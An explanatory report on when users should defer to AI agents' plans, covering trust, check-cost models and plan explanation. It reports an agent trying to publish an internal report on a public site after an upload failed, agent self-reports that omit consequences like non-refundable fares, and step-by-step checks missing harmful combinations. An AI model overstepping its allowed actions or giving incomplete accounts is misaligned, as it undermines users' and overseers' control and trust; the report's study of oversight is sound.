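# When users defer to an AI agent's plan they cannot see or check

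## What it means to defer to an agent's plan

An AI agent carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions with tools such as a browser, file system or email account. Unlike a chatbot that only replies to questions, an agent can edit files, send messages and spend money on the user's behalf. Software developers adopted agents first, and others are now following. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest outside software development. Most people who hand over a task want the result and have little interest in going through the steps. Often they couldn't judge the steps if they tried, but they accept the agent's plan anyway.

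Suppose a user asks an agent to book a return trip to a conference in Lisbon for under £600. The agent works through about eight steps. It reads the conference website for the dates, looks in the user's calendar, searches for flights, drops those over budget, picks a fare, fills in the passenger details, pays with the stored card and emails the confirmation. At the fifth step, it picks a non-refundable fare at £548 when a refundable seat on the same plane costs £590. The user hadn't said whether the ticket should be refundable.

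Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that researchers have no agreed definition of an agent, and it defines one as an AI system with tools for taking actions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an entity built on a large language model that perceives its context, makes decisions and acts. Neither definition requires a written plan, and an agent's plan is the steps it intends to take towards a goal, written down or not. In the set-up studied in *Plan-Then-Execute*, where tasks included flight booking, the agent drafts a step-by-step plan and then turns it into a sequence of tool calls. Other agents draft no plan and choose each action after observing the result of the last. *SafetyDrift* (2026) models agents this way.

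Picking the fare was an implicit decision, meaning a choice that the user's request left open and that the agent made without asking. Implicit decisions are not errors in themselves. Booking a trip involves dozens of small choices, and a user who had to make each one would do better to book alone. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents handle risk, holds that an agent can still count as doing what the user asked when it makes a choice the request left open, but not when it changes, postpones or redirects the requested outcome. By that standard the travel agent did its job. People often find out what they left open only when they see the decision. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes a tool called Sidecar that lists another agent's decisions, and one person who tried it said it had turned up "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about."

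The booking leaves up to three records, which may not agree. The trace is what the user can see of the agent's reasoning and actions, perhaps a line reading "Selected best available fare" and a screenshot of the payment page. (*SafetyDrift* uses the word for the complete sequence of actions and observations.) The action log lists the actions the agent took and is written by the surrounding software, not by the agent. Someone who read through it could find the click on the non-refundable option. The self-report is the agent's own closing account: "I booked your trip for £548, within budget." That message is true but doesn't mention refunds. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), which classifies what service agents disclose, marks a consequence as absent when it exists but the agent does not disclose it at the point of decision. These consequences include irreversible effects.

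### Four ways a plan can escape checking

In the simplest case, a user asks for a ticket and the agent buys it without showing a plan. A user may also never see a written plan if another AI agent approves it on their behalf. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night in which coding agents built eleven features of an iPhone app in 14.6 hours. Before each feature, one agent wrote a plan and another, acting as manager, approved it. Two further AI reviewers then checked the code. The procedure did not require the developer to read any of the plans.

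Users may also see the whole plan but be unable to judge it because it is too long or too technical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what an overseer would have to follow: the agent's reasoning, the tools it selects, the inputs it gives them, its exchanges with other components and the content it produces, all of it dense and arriving faster than a person can read. In the travel case, the fare conditions might appear on the screen as an airline booking code that the user cannot interpret. A product that shows more of the plan may therefore give users more than they can read or understand. Shortening the plan does not necessarily help, because "choose the best fare" is easy to read but hides the decision that matters.

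Sometimes a user reads, understands and approves a plan, and the agent then does something else. The cause can be innocent. Suppose the approved plan named a refundable fare, but the last such seat sold while the user was reading, so the agent bought the next cheapest ticket and carried on. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic describes a more serious case from its own offices, in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the action. A person who approves a plan treats it as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, a phrase that Mitchell and colleagues repeat from research on developers, and the approval is only as reliable as that assumption. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, recommends separating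 what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keeping the boundaries in place when the agent changes its plan. Permission to use a payment card is broad enough to cover a ticket the user didn't ask for.

The last possibility is that every step looks fine and the harm lies in their combination. *SafetyDrift* defines safety drift as a case where safe(aₜ | contextₜ), the judgement that the action at step t is safe given its immediate context, is true at every step but the sequence as a whole violates a safety requirement. In the paper's example, reading an internal document and sending an email are each safe, but reading a document that contains passwords and then sending an email can leak them. For the traveller, suppose the conference website gives a date two weeks away for telling speakers whether their talks have been accepted. Reading that page and buying a cheap ticket are each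 harmless, but together they leave the user with a non-refundable flight to a conference that may turn the talk down. *SafetyDrift* concludes that checking step by step "fundamentally cannot detect" such cases. That follows if each check looks only at the immediate context, as the definition assumes. A reviewer who remembered the first step while judging the fifth could still catch the problem, though few approval prompts encourage this.

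### Trust, reliance and deference

Research on how people work with AI usually distinguishes trust from reliance, though everyday speech does not. Trust is an attitude that a person reports about a system, while reliance is behaviour, such as taking the system's advice or altering its output. He et al. treat the two as closely related but distinct, because worries about accountability, among other things, can make people act differently from what they believe. For example, a user may trust the travel agent completely but still open the fare conditions because an employer will ask about them. Someone with a taxi waiting may press "approve" despite distrusting the agent.

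Deference is narrower than reliance and means accepting an agent's plan or action without judging it on its merits. A user who reads the fare conditions, compares £548 with £590 and buys the cheaper ticket relies on the agent's search but does not defer to it about the fare, whereas a user who pays without looking does. Both users approve the purchase, so researchers cannot measure deference from the number of approvals alone.

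Deference is warranted when the user has good reason to expect the agent to serve the user's aims at least as well as the user's own checking would. This depends on the reasons available at the time, so a user can defer on good grounds and still lose £548, or defer recklessly and still have a good trip. Overreliance means accepting an agent's output when it is wrong, whatever reasons the user had for trusting it. Under-reliance means turning down help from a system that would have done better than the person. Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong.

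One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. Silence matters a lot with agents. Because the travel agent raised no warning about the fare, the user may easily conclude that there was nothing to warn about.

### Why a plan is not like an answer

Conventional AI systems mostly produced one output at a time, such as a prediction or a risk score, and overseeing them meant checking whether that output was correct. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents are much harder to oversee. One reason is that errors carry forward. If the travel agent misreads the conference dates at the start, the ticket will be for the wrong week even if every later step goes perfectly. Small error rates also compound. An agent that got each of eight steps right 95% of the time, with independent errors,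 would get all eight right only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). This calculation doesn't estimate any real product's reliability, because real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, and their errors are not independent.

A wrong answer about baggage rules does no harm until somebody acts on it, and the reader can check it first. But once an agent has paid for a ticket, a user who finds a mistake still has to recover the money. Mitchell and colleagues argue for supervising agents while they run, largely because agents can take actions that are hard or impossible to reverse.

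Users state only part of what they want, and this is the difficulty that better engineering is least likely to remove. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests whether agents meet requirements that people expect but never mention. In one example, a user asks for "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment. An agent that silences the phone has obeyed, but may have missed that emergency contacts should still get through. "Under £600" is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean "as cheap as possible" or "I can spend up to £600, so use it to keep my options open". Comparing the plan with the request cannot settle which meaning is right. The user knows, or would know if asked, so even an agent that never made a factual mistake would leave its user something to check.

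### Before, during and after the run

A person can check an agent's work at three moments. The first is plan approval, before the run, when the user may be able to accept, edit or reject the whole plan. Nothing has happened yet, so changing the plan takes only time. But the agent has not yet met most of the choices it will face. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of agents that operate a web browser, points out that agents make many assumptions at decision points that nobody can predict when the plan is agreed. For example, a plan that the travel agent wrote before searching could hardly mention a £548 fare.

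During the run, the product may use step approval, in which the user accepts or rejects one proposed action at a time. The user can also watch and interrupt. At this stage the user can see the fare's price and conditions before paying. But the prompt about the fare arrives among many others, and users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of such prompts. In most Claude apps, an automated check now allows or blocks actions by default. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. It is doubtful whether such a check would stop a £548 purchase that is irreversible but also more or less what the user asked for.

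After the run, the user reviews the finished work using the self-report, the trace and sometimes the action log. Whether the user can still stop a mistake from taking effect depends on the task. According to Anthropic, agents at the robotics company Nuro work overnight and hand over proposed code changes for engineers to review by morning. The engineers can still reject those changes, but a traveller who reads the confirmation email has already bought the ticket. The traveller must then rely on contestability, the practical ability to find, challenge and reverse or remedy a mistaken decision or action. A non-refundable fare leaves very little of that ability.

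### How long agents work alone in late 2026

The more an agent does between contacts with its user, the more the user has to check at once. The best-known measure of agents' abilities is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, timed by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent succeeds with a given reliability, often 50%. This does not directly measure how much an agent does between contacts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, stresses that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can act unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

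The length of the tasks that agents can complete has grown quickly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The February figure may reflect a stricter standard of reliability, so comparing it with the working-week figure does not give a rate of growth.

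Running times are shorter and vary widely. In early 2026, the median turn in Claude Code, from the agent's start to its next stop, lasted about 45 seconds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model averages roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use. Blahunka's agents ran for 14.6 hours, but the model was working for only 26% of that time.

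AI agents are not as good at judgement as they are at long tasks. Faisal reports that METR found models still do worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. People are delegating more work to agents anyway. By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams were logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week, which leaves little chance of following every step each agent takes.

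## When deferring is justified and when a check is worth its cost

People accept most of what they know from others without checking it. Philosophers have described when this is reasonable, mostly with doctors, scientists and other human experts in mind. An AI agent meets some of the conditions they set but not others. Even where deferring is reasonable, a quick look at the plan may be worthwhile, depending on how much effort it takes and what it is likely to reveal.

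### Reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) starts from the fact that everyone believes far more than they could verify. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never seen the studies. Hardwig argues that such a belief is rational if the layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it. The layperson's evidence is then about the expert, such as evidence that the expert has done the necessary research, and not about lung cancer. Hardwig thinks this can be enough even if the layperson could not do the research, judge it or understand it. People who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

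The traveller booking a flight to Lisbon would have reason to trust the agent's choice if it had a good record on similar bookings, or if an action log showed that it had searched the airlines. A high score on a programming benchmark would be a much weaker reason, because programming has little to do with finding fares.

People can also rely on one expert to vouch for another, but Hardwig points out that the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. This is a problem when one AI agent approves another's plan, as in Blahunka's overnight coding runs. For example, if a reviewing agent reads only "choose the best fare" and never opens the fare conditions, its approval gives the user no new reason to think the fare is suitable.

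Hardwig says laypeople may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is hiding a mistake. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself. By the same reasoning, a user who cannot judge an agent's steps has more reason than one who can to ask whether the company behind it earns a commission on, for example, a ticket it books. Hardwig also says deference cannot be rational if people have no way to find out who the experts are. Users are close to that position when a new agent has no record on the kind of task they give it.

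### Should the agent's judgement replace the user's?

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that people who recognise a better judge should stop weighing their own opinion against that judge's. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls this the Track Record Argument. Suppose the agent picks the better of two fares 95% of the time, the user does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 23% of bookings, and the agent is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. A user who always defers gets the worse fare 5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a user who overrules the agent in a random half of the disagreements.

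Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) applies Raz's idea to belief. On this view, an authority's belief gives other people a "preemptive" reason, which replaces their own reasons rather than adding to them. They still have their old reasons but no longer weigh them, just as a driver at a red light doesn't weigh the law against being late. People are justified in treating someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing that person than by working it out themselves. Zagzebski sees no conflict with autonomy, because people who govern their own beliefs well will sometimes conclude that they should defer.

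Lackey objects that if an authority's advice replaces people's own reasons, they can't reject the authority's outrageous mistakes. Zagzebski's own example is a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski replies that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But the patient can see that the advice is absurd only by using what they already know about pills, and Lackey points out that the authority was supposed to have replaced those reasons.

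Lackey also argues that a good track record is not a reason to defer every time, since following the authority except when its advice is highly doubtful would do better. In the fare example, the agent is wrong and the user right on 4% of bookings. If the user overruled the agent only when it seemed glaringly wrong, and so caught half of those errors but rejected a good choice on 0.5% of bookings, the error rate would fall from 5% to 3.5%.

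Lackey would rather treat experts as advisors, whose word is evidence to weigh alongside other evidence. Advisors must be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's cases, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague said so, without having seen the test results. The diagnosis is correct, but Lackey argues that the oncologist is in no position to assert it. An agent that passes on another agent's result can be in the same position. If the user asks why it chose a particular fare, it may still give a fluent explanation, but that explanation is useful only if it draws on a record of the search.

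Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends a narrower version of Zagzebski's view, in which an expert's judgement displaces only the layperson's reasons within the expert's own field. It does so on three conditions. The layperson must have no reason to think that

- they hold relevant evidence that the expert lacks;
- the expert's judgement rests on reasons from outside the field;
- the same evidence could support more than one rational answer.

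Grundmann thinks that laypeople dealing with experts typically meet these conditions. Users of agents often won't meet them. The traveller may know that the conference could still turn down the talk, but the agent has not been told this. The agent's choice may rest on a guess about how much risk the traveller will accept, which is not a matter of expertise in air fares. Both the £548 ticket and the refundable one at £590 are reasonable choices. So even on Grundmann's view, the traveller still has some reasons of their own for judging the plan.

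Grundmann also warns that expert judgements can look absurd and still be right. A beginner in logic may be sure that an argument is invalid when the instructor correctly calls it valid. Similarly, a route to Lisbon through an unexpected city might look like a mistake but be the cheapest. Lackey's policy of overruling doubtful advice works only if the user's doubts are a fairly good guide to the agent's mistakes.

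### Trust that stops asking questions

Few users reason like this each time they press "approve". Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a kind of trust in which a person is disposed to accept that something will do its job and to resist reopening the question. People can trust a climbing rope or an online calendar this way, so nobody has to settle whether an AI agent has intentions or goodwill before asking whether users trust it.

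Nguyen argues that people need this attitude because they can't keep everything under review. Climbers can't concentrate on the climb if they keep wondering about the rope, though trusting it leaves them badly exposed if it is faulty. In Nguyen's calendar example, which is close to automation bias, someone who trusts their calendar assumes they have nowhere to be when it shows no appointments.

People can have this kind of trust despite general doubts. Nguyen imagines a researcher who studies how unreliable memory is but never questions what she remembers having for breakfast. A user might likewise agree that AI agents make mistakes and still accept every plan. Asking people whether they think agents are reliable may therefore reveal little about whether they check the agents' plans.

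Nguyen also describes how nervous climbers learn to trust their equipment by jumping off the wall again and again until falling becomes boring. Each jump tests the rope, and a failure would be obvious. Approving an agent's plans can become just as boring on far weaker evidence, because a traveller whose trip goes smoothly may never find out that the agent missed a better fare.

### Deferring about means and about ends

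An agent may know much more than its user about which flights to Lisbon exist, what they cost and when they land, so it can be the better judge of means. That knowledge does not qualify it to decide how much the user should risk to save £42. The user is the authority on ends, meaning what they want from the trip, including how much saving money matters compared with being able to cancel.

In Grundmann's nearest example, a doctor looks at a brain scan and tells a suffering patient that nothing hurts. The patient may reject this, because the patient feels the pain and the doctor has only indirect evidence of it. Preferences are less immediate than pain, and people are sometimes wrong about what they will want. An agent with a long record of past bookings might predict a traveller's choice better than the traveller could. But travellers have authority over the choice because the money and the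 trip are theirs, as well as because they know themselves, so they may overrule even a well-founded prediction.

Means and ends are hard to separate in practice. An agent told to "pick a fare" has to trade money against flexibility, even though the instruction seems to be only about means. A good way to divide the work is for the agent to establish that the refundable seat costs £42 more and for the user to decide whether that is worth paying. For minor trade-offs, the agent can act on its best guess. The user also has no special authority over some ends, such as those set by an employer's travel policy.

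An agent's excellent record at finding fares is a good reason to believe it about which fares are available, but a much weaker reason to let it choose between them when the user's wishes are unclear and the difference matters.

### A rule for when to check

A user should check a plan when the loss that the check is expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the plan contains an error, d is the chance that the check finds an error if there is one, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of checking. This is simple expected-utility reasoning. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz as the origin of using such reasoning for single decisions about when software should step in.

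Suppose there is a 5% chance that the Lisbon booking contains an error, and that finding it before payment would save £400 on average. Checking takes nine minutes, which the traveller values at £20 an hour, so it costs £3. If the plan sets out the dates, price and fare conditions clearly, the traveller might catch 80% of errors, which makes the check worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £400 = £16. If the plan is only "book best available flight", the traveller might catch 10%, and the check is worth £2. With these figures, a check has to catch at least 15% of errors to be worth the £3.

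The agent is equally reliable in both cases, and an error would do just as much harm. The only reason not to check the opaque plan is that the traveller is unlikely to see what is wrong with it. Opacity lowers d, and it may also raise c if the user spends longer trying to make sense of the plan. This is awkward because agents' makers can reduce checking by having plans reveal less, which gives a sensible user less reason to read them.

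Without a check, errors still cost the traveller an average of £20 per booking (0.05 × £400). The rule only covers whether to check a task the user has already handed over, and the user can also choose not to hand it over. If using the agent saves only £10 worth of time, the traveller should book the flight without it.

Checks can also do harm, because users sometimes reject good plans. Let f be the chance that the user rejects a plan with nothing wrong with it, and R the cost of doing so, such as the time spent starting again or a fare that sells out meanwhile. Checking is then worthwhile when

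p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R

The table uses the earlier figures and assumes that each wrongly rejected plan costs £50.

| Check | d | f | Value of errors caught | Cost of good plans rejected | Net value after £3 for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear plan, no good plans rejected | 0.8 | 0 | £16.00 | £0 | £13.00 |
| Clear plan, careful user | 0.8 | 0.1 | £16.00 | £4.75 | £8.25 |
| Clear plan, suspicious user | 0.8 | 0.3 | £16.00 | £14.25 | −£1.25 |
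| Opaque plan, no good plans rejected | 0.1 | 0 | £2.00 | £0 | −£1.00 |
| Opaque plan, user guessing | 0.1 | 0.1 | £2.00 | £4.75 | −£5.75 |

The guessing user rejects one plan in ten at random, and so catches one error in ten. Someone who rejected every plan would catch every error but lose a great deal of money. A high detection rate is therefore not useful by itself. Users have to reject bad plans more often than good ones, which is hard when the plans are opaque. Raz's advice to always defer suits a user who can't tell good plans from bad, while Lackey's suits one who can at least recognise glaring errors.

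Users rarely know p, and their guesses can be poor. Some participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment thought online shopping too trivial to need much checking, though agents often failed at it. The rule also leaves out what a check teaches the user about the agent. Lackey warns that people who have relied entirely on an authority are left with almost no evidence of their own if they later lose faith in it. An occasional check may therefore be worth making even when it takes slightly more effort than it saves.

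### Where to put checks in a long task

In a task of many steps, the user must also decide when to check. Checking every step takes a lot of time, but if the user checks only at the end, one early mistake can spoil everything after it. To guide their design, Zhou and colleagues first ran a small study in which eight people each supervised agents on five tasks, including booking travel, filling a grocery basket and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants checked every step of the first task, and one said of doing so, "I'd rather do it myself." They checked only the final result of the other four, and seven of the eight were unhappy with that.

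Most participants dealt with errors the same way, which Zhou and colleagues call the confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo pattern. They first compared the final screen with what they had wanted. If it looked wrong, they went through the history from the beginning to find the first bad step. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid that step and the ones after it. In the travel task, for example, the agent's description of a step read "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed July 9.

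Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to ask the user for confirmation. Its inputs for each step are

- the probability that the agent gets the step right;
- the time the user needs to confirm that everything up to that step is correct;
- the time the user needs to inspect the step while looking for an error;
- the time the agent needs to redo it.

The objective is to minimise the expected time until the whole task is correctly finished. The model assumes that once a step goes wrong, everything after it is wrong until someone corrects it. If the user has confirmed the work up to step i and next checks at step j, the expected remaining time is

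T[i, j] = confirm(j) + P(no error by j) × T\*[j] + Σₘ P(first error at m) × (diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + T\*[m−1])

The sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j where the first error could be. T\*[j] is the expected time from step j onwards under the best schedule of later checks. Correction time doesn't affect which schedule is best, because the user has to correct every error no matter when the checks happen. The calculation starts from the compulsory final check and works backwards. In one five-step example, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right and an 85% to 90% chance on each of the others. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the best schedule is to check after steps 2, 3 and 5.

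Zhou and colleagues then tested the model with 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 81% of participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

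These results are good evidence that checking partway through can save time when agents often fail. Zhou and colleagues set the simulated agents' reliability between 87.5% and 93% per step, so that an agent would complete about a third of the tasks without a mistake. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, which gave people good reason to stay alert. Participants spent about 78% of the measured time waiting for the agent. Someone who does other work while waiting loses less from a redo but more from each interruption, which would favour fewer checks.

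The model minimises time on the assumption that a check always reveals whether the work is correct. The formative study gives some reason to doubt this, because participants failed to identify an existing error in five of its 40 trials. In three of these, all in the cooking game, people saw that something had gone wrong but couldn't find the first mistake. The other two were hotel bookings where it was unclear what counted as wrong, for instance when the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. Whether such a choice is wrong depends on the user's goals, but the model requires a clear line between correct and incorrect results.

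Missed errors do more damage in the model than in a single check, because after each confirmation the model assumes all earlier steps are correct and doesn't revisit them. In the earlier example, the agent gets each of eight steps right 95% of the time and the whole run right about 66% of the time. If the user checks the run and finds nothing wrong, the model raises the probability that it is correct to 100%. The true probability is about 91% if the check catches 80% of errors, but if it catches only 10%, the probability is 69%, barely higher than before the check.

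Missed errors can also distort the schedule of checks. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the estimate of the agent's reliability as it works, by counting successes and failures. If the agent fails on 5% of steps and the user notices one failure in ten, the count will put its success rate at 99.5%. The schedule would then include fewer checks even though the user is missing most of the errors.

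Adding more checks does not always help. Two checks that each catch half of the errors will together catch three quarters if their misses are independent. But if the user misses an error because the screen never shows the fare conditions, a second look at the same screen won't reveal it. A better schedule of checks would account for how visible errors are at each point, which researchers can measure by planting mistakes and counting how many of them people catch.

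A rule for when to check would have to count money as well as time. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation of a 16-step task, the best schedule is a single check at the end once the agent gets 99% of steps right. About 15% of those runs would still contain a mistake, and the agent may already have paid for something before the check. Zhou and colleagues leave financial and irreversible harm to future work, and suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions.

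In the Lisbon booking, a £3 check is worth making before the agent pays, but not afterwards. At 99% reliability per step, there is a 6% chance of an error in the six steps before payment. If an error would cost £400 and the check catches 80% of errors, checking then is worth about £19. Once the agent has paid for a non-refundable ticket, finding the error might recover only £40. The same check is then worth about £2.50, even though two more steps could have gone wrong.

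## How research on automated planning explains a plan

Checking a plan is more useful when the user can see why the agent chose it. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that studies how to compute sequences of actions, have defined what such an explanation must contain. Their planners, which are not language models, search for a sequence of actions using an explicit description of the task. Researchers can therefore compare that description with what the user believes and work out exactly which differences matter.

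### What a planner works from

The description is a model of the task. In classical planning it has five parts, which Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, write as M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩:

- F is the set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the arm is tucked in";
- A is the set of actions the agent can take;
- I is the starting state, meaning the facts that are true at the beginning;
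- G is the goal, meaning the facts that must be true at the end;
- C gives the cost of each action, in money, time or anything else worth saving.

Every action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Sreedharan and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before moving. In the robot's model, the preconditions of "move" are therefore that the arm is tucked in and the torso is low. The action "tuck" makes both true, because it also lowers the torso. To carry a block across a room, Fetch picks it up, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down.

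A plan is valid if every action's preconditions are true when that action starts and the goal is true at the end. A program can check this by going through the plan one action at a time. A plan is optimal if no valid plan has a lower total cost. This is much harder to check because it means ruling out every lower-cost alternative.

### Correcting the user's picture of the agent

Someone who doesn't know that the Fetch robot can topple over will wonder why it tucks in its arm instead of just picking up the block and moving on. Model reconciliation explains a plan by correcting the user's understanding of the agent's model until the plan is also optimal according to that understanding.

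Suppose an agent is planning a delivery. The user thinks route A costs 4 and route B costs 7, so expects the agent to take A. The agent chooses B because it knows about roadworks that add 6 to the cost of A. It also knows that the loading bay has moved, which does not change the cost of either route.

Let π be the agent's plan, Mₐ the agent's model, Mᵤ the user's picture of that model and E a set of corrections. C(π, M) is the cost of the plan according to model M, and C\*(M) is the cost of the cheapest valid plan according to M. The corrections explain the plan if

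C(π, Mₐ) = C\*(Mₐ)

C(π, Mᵤ + E) = C\*(Mᵤ + E)

The upper line requires the plan to be optimal in the agent's own model, and the lower line requires it to be optimal in the user's model after the corrections. With two differences between the models, the agent can choose from four sets of corrections.

| Corrections the agent gives | Cost of A in the user's picture | Cost of B in the user's picture | Is B optimal there? |
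|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 | No |
| Loading bay | 4 | 7 | No |
| Roadworks | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| Roadworks and loading bay | 10 | 7 | Yes |

Listing every difference always works, but it can give the user too much irrelevant detail. Sreedharan and colleagues call the smallest set of differences that meets the condition a minimally complete explanation. Here it contains only the roadworks. Their algorithm finds this set by starting from the user's picture and trying single corrections, then pairs and so on, until the plan becomes optimal. The search can take a long time because each attempt involves solving a planning problem, and 20 differences would give more than a million possible sets.

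In the rule for when to check, a short explanation lowers c, the effort of checking, because the user can read one sentence about roadworks and ignore the rest of what the agent knows.

The shortest explanation of a plan can stop working when the user learns more. For the Fetch robot, the shortest explanation is that it must tuck in its arm before moving. If the user later learns that the torso must also be low, but not that tucking in the arm lowers it, the plan will seem to be missing a step. It is safer to explain that the torso must be low and that tucking in the arm lowers it, because nothing else the user could learn about the robot's model would then make the plan look wrong. This longer explanation suits people who will work with the same agent for a long time.

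### Asking why the agent didn't do something else

Model reconciliation shows that the agent's plan is at least as good as every alternative, but users often have one particular alternative in mind. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people videos of plans in three settings and collected 168 questions about them. They classed about 90% as contrastive, meaning questions of the form "why A rather than B?". That figure depends on a broad definition, because the largest group, with 75 questions, asked why an action was in the plan "rather than not being used", which describes almost any question about why an agent did something.

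Krarup and colleagues answer these questions through model restriction. Their system turns the user's question into a constraint, adds it to the model and runs the same planner again. It then checks the new plan against the original model and shows the two plans side by side with their costs. For example, if the user asks why the agent chose route B instead of route A, the system makes the planner use A and shows that A costs 10 and B costs 7.

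The system can give this answer without knowing what the user believes, which is a big advantage over model reconciliation. But a user who thinks A costs 4 will be puzzled by the figure of 10 until the agent mentions the roadworks, so the two methods work well together.

Contrastive questions are especially useful where the agent has made a trade-off on the user's behalf. If the traveller to Lisbon asks "why not a refundable seat?", the answer is that it costs £42 more, and the traveller can decide whether to pay it. (Researchers have also tried showing users of language-model agents the options that the agent passed over.)

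However, the traveller has to think of the question. In a pilot study for *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) found that people without planning experience often struggled to come up with questions and asked only a narrow range. Their system therefore suggests questions.

A question can also improve the plan. Planners often run out of time before they find the best plan, and the constraint a question adds can steer them towards a better one. When Krarup and colleagues tested their system on 840 questions that a program had generated at random, one question shortened a plan from about 256 time units to about 171, even though nobody had noticed a weakness in the original. Users can therefore ask "why not B?" to dispute a plan as well as to understand it. Answering a question typically added less than four seconds to the planning time, but the planner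 found no answer within the time limit for 86 of the questions.

The comparison is fair only if the new plan makes real use of the action the user suggested. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a warehouse robot drives away from a shelf where a pallet is waiting, and the user asks why it didn't pick the pallet up. The planner then produces a plan in which the robot has to pick it up. This plan takes 23.5 time units, compared with 20 for the original, but the robot puts the pallet straight back down and another robot collects it later. The user wanted to know whether the first robot should have delivered the pallet, which the comparison doesn't show. Cashmore and colleagues suggest making the planner keep searching until it finds a plan in which the user's action contributes to the goal, but they doubt that a constraint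 can guarantee this in advance.

### Plans that need no explanation

An agent can avoid explaining itself by doing what the user expects, which researchers call explicable planning. In the delivery example, the agent would take route A, even though its cost is 10 and B's is only 7. Sreedharan and colleagues score a plan by how far it is from the closest plan the user expects, which they can measure by comparing the plans' costs or actions. An agent can also compromise by explaining a little and choosing a plan that is somewhat less surprising than the best one but has a higher cost.

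This makes sense for a robot moving among people, who may get hurt if it does something unexpected. It is less suitable for a user deciding whether to defer to a plan, because someone who sees the expected route has little reason to look further. They pay 3 more than they need to and never hear about the roadworks. Users may therefore check a plan too little when it looks right.

### What happened when people used these explanations

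*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested model reconciliation in a mock search-and-rescue operation. A robot inside a damaged building knew which paths rubble had blocked, while its human commander outside had an old map.

In one study, 22 people played the robot and each explained 12 plans by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve participants only had to show that each plan would work and was the best available, and they mostly listed every difference between the robot's map and the commander's. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most gave the smallest set of differences that was sufficient. People therefore seem to produce minimal explanations naturally when they have to be brief, but this doesn't show that the explanations help the people who receive them.

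In the other study, 27 people played the commander. Each saw 12 maps and had to decide whether the robot's plan was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. People who asked for explanations usually gave the right answer, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

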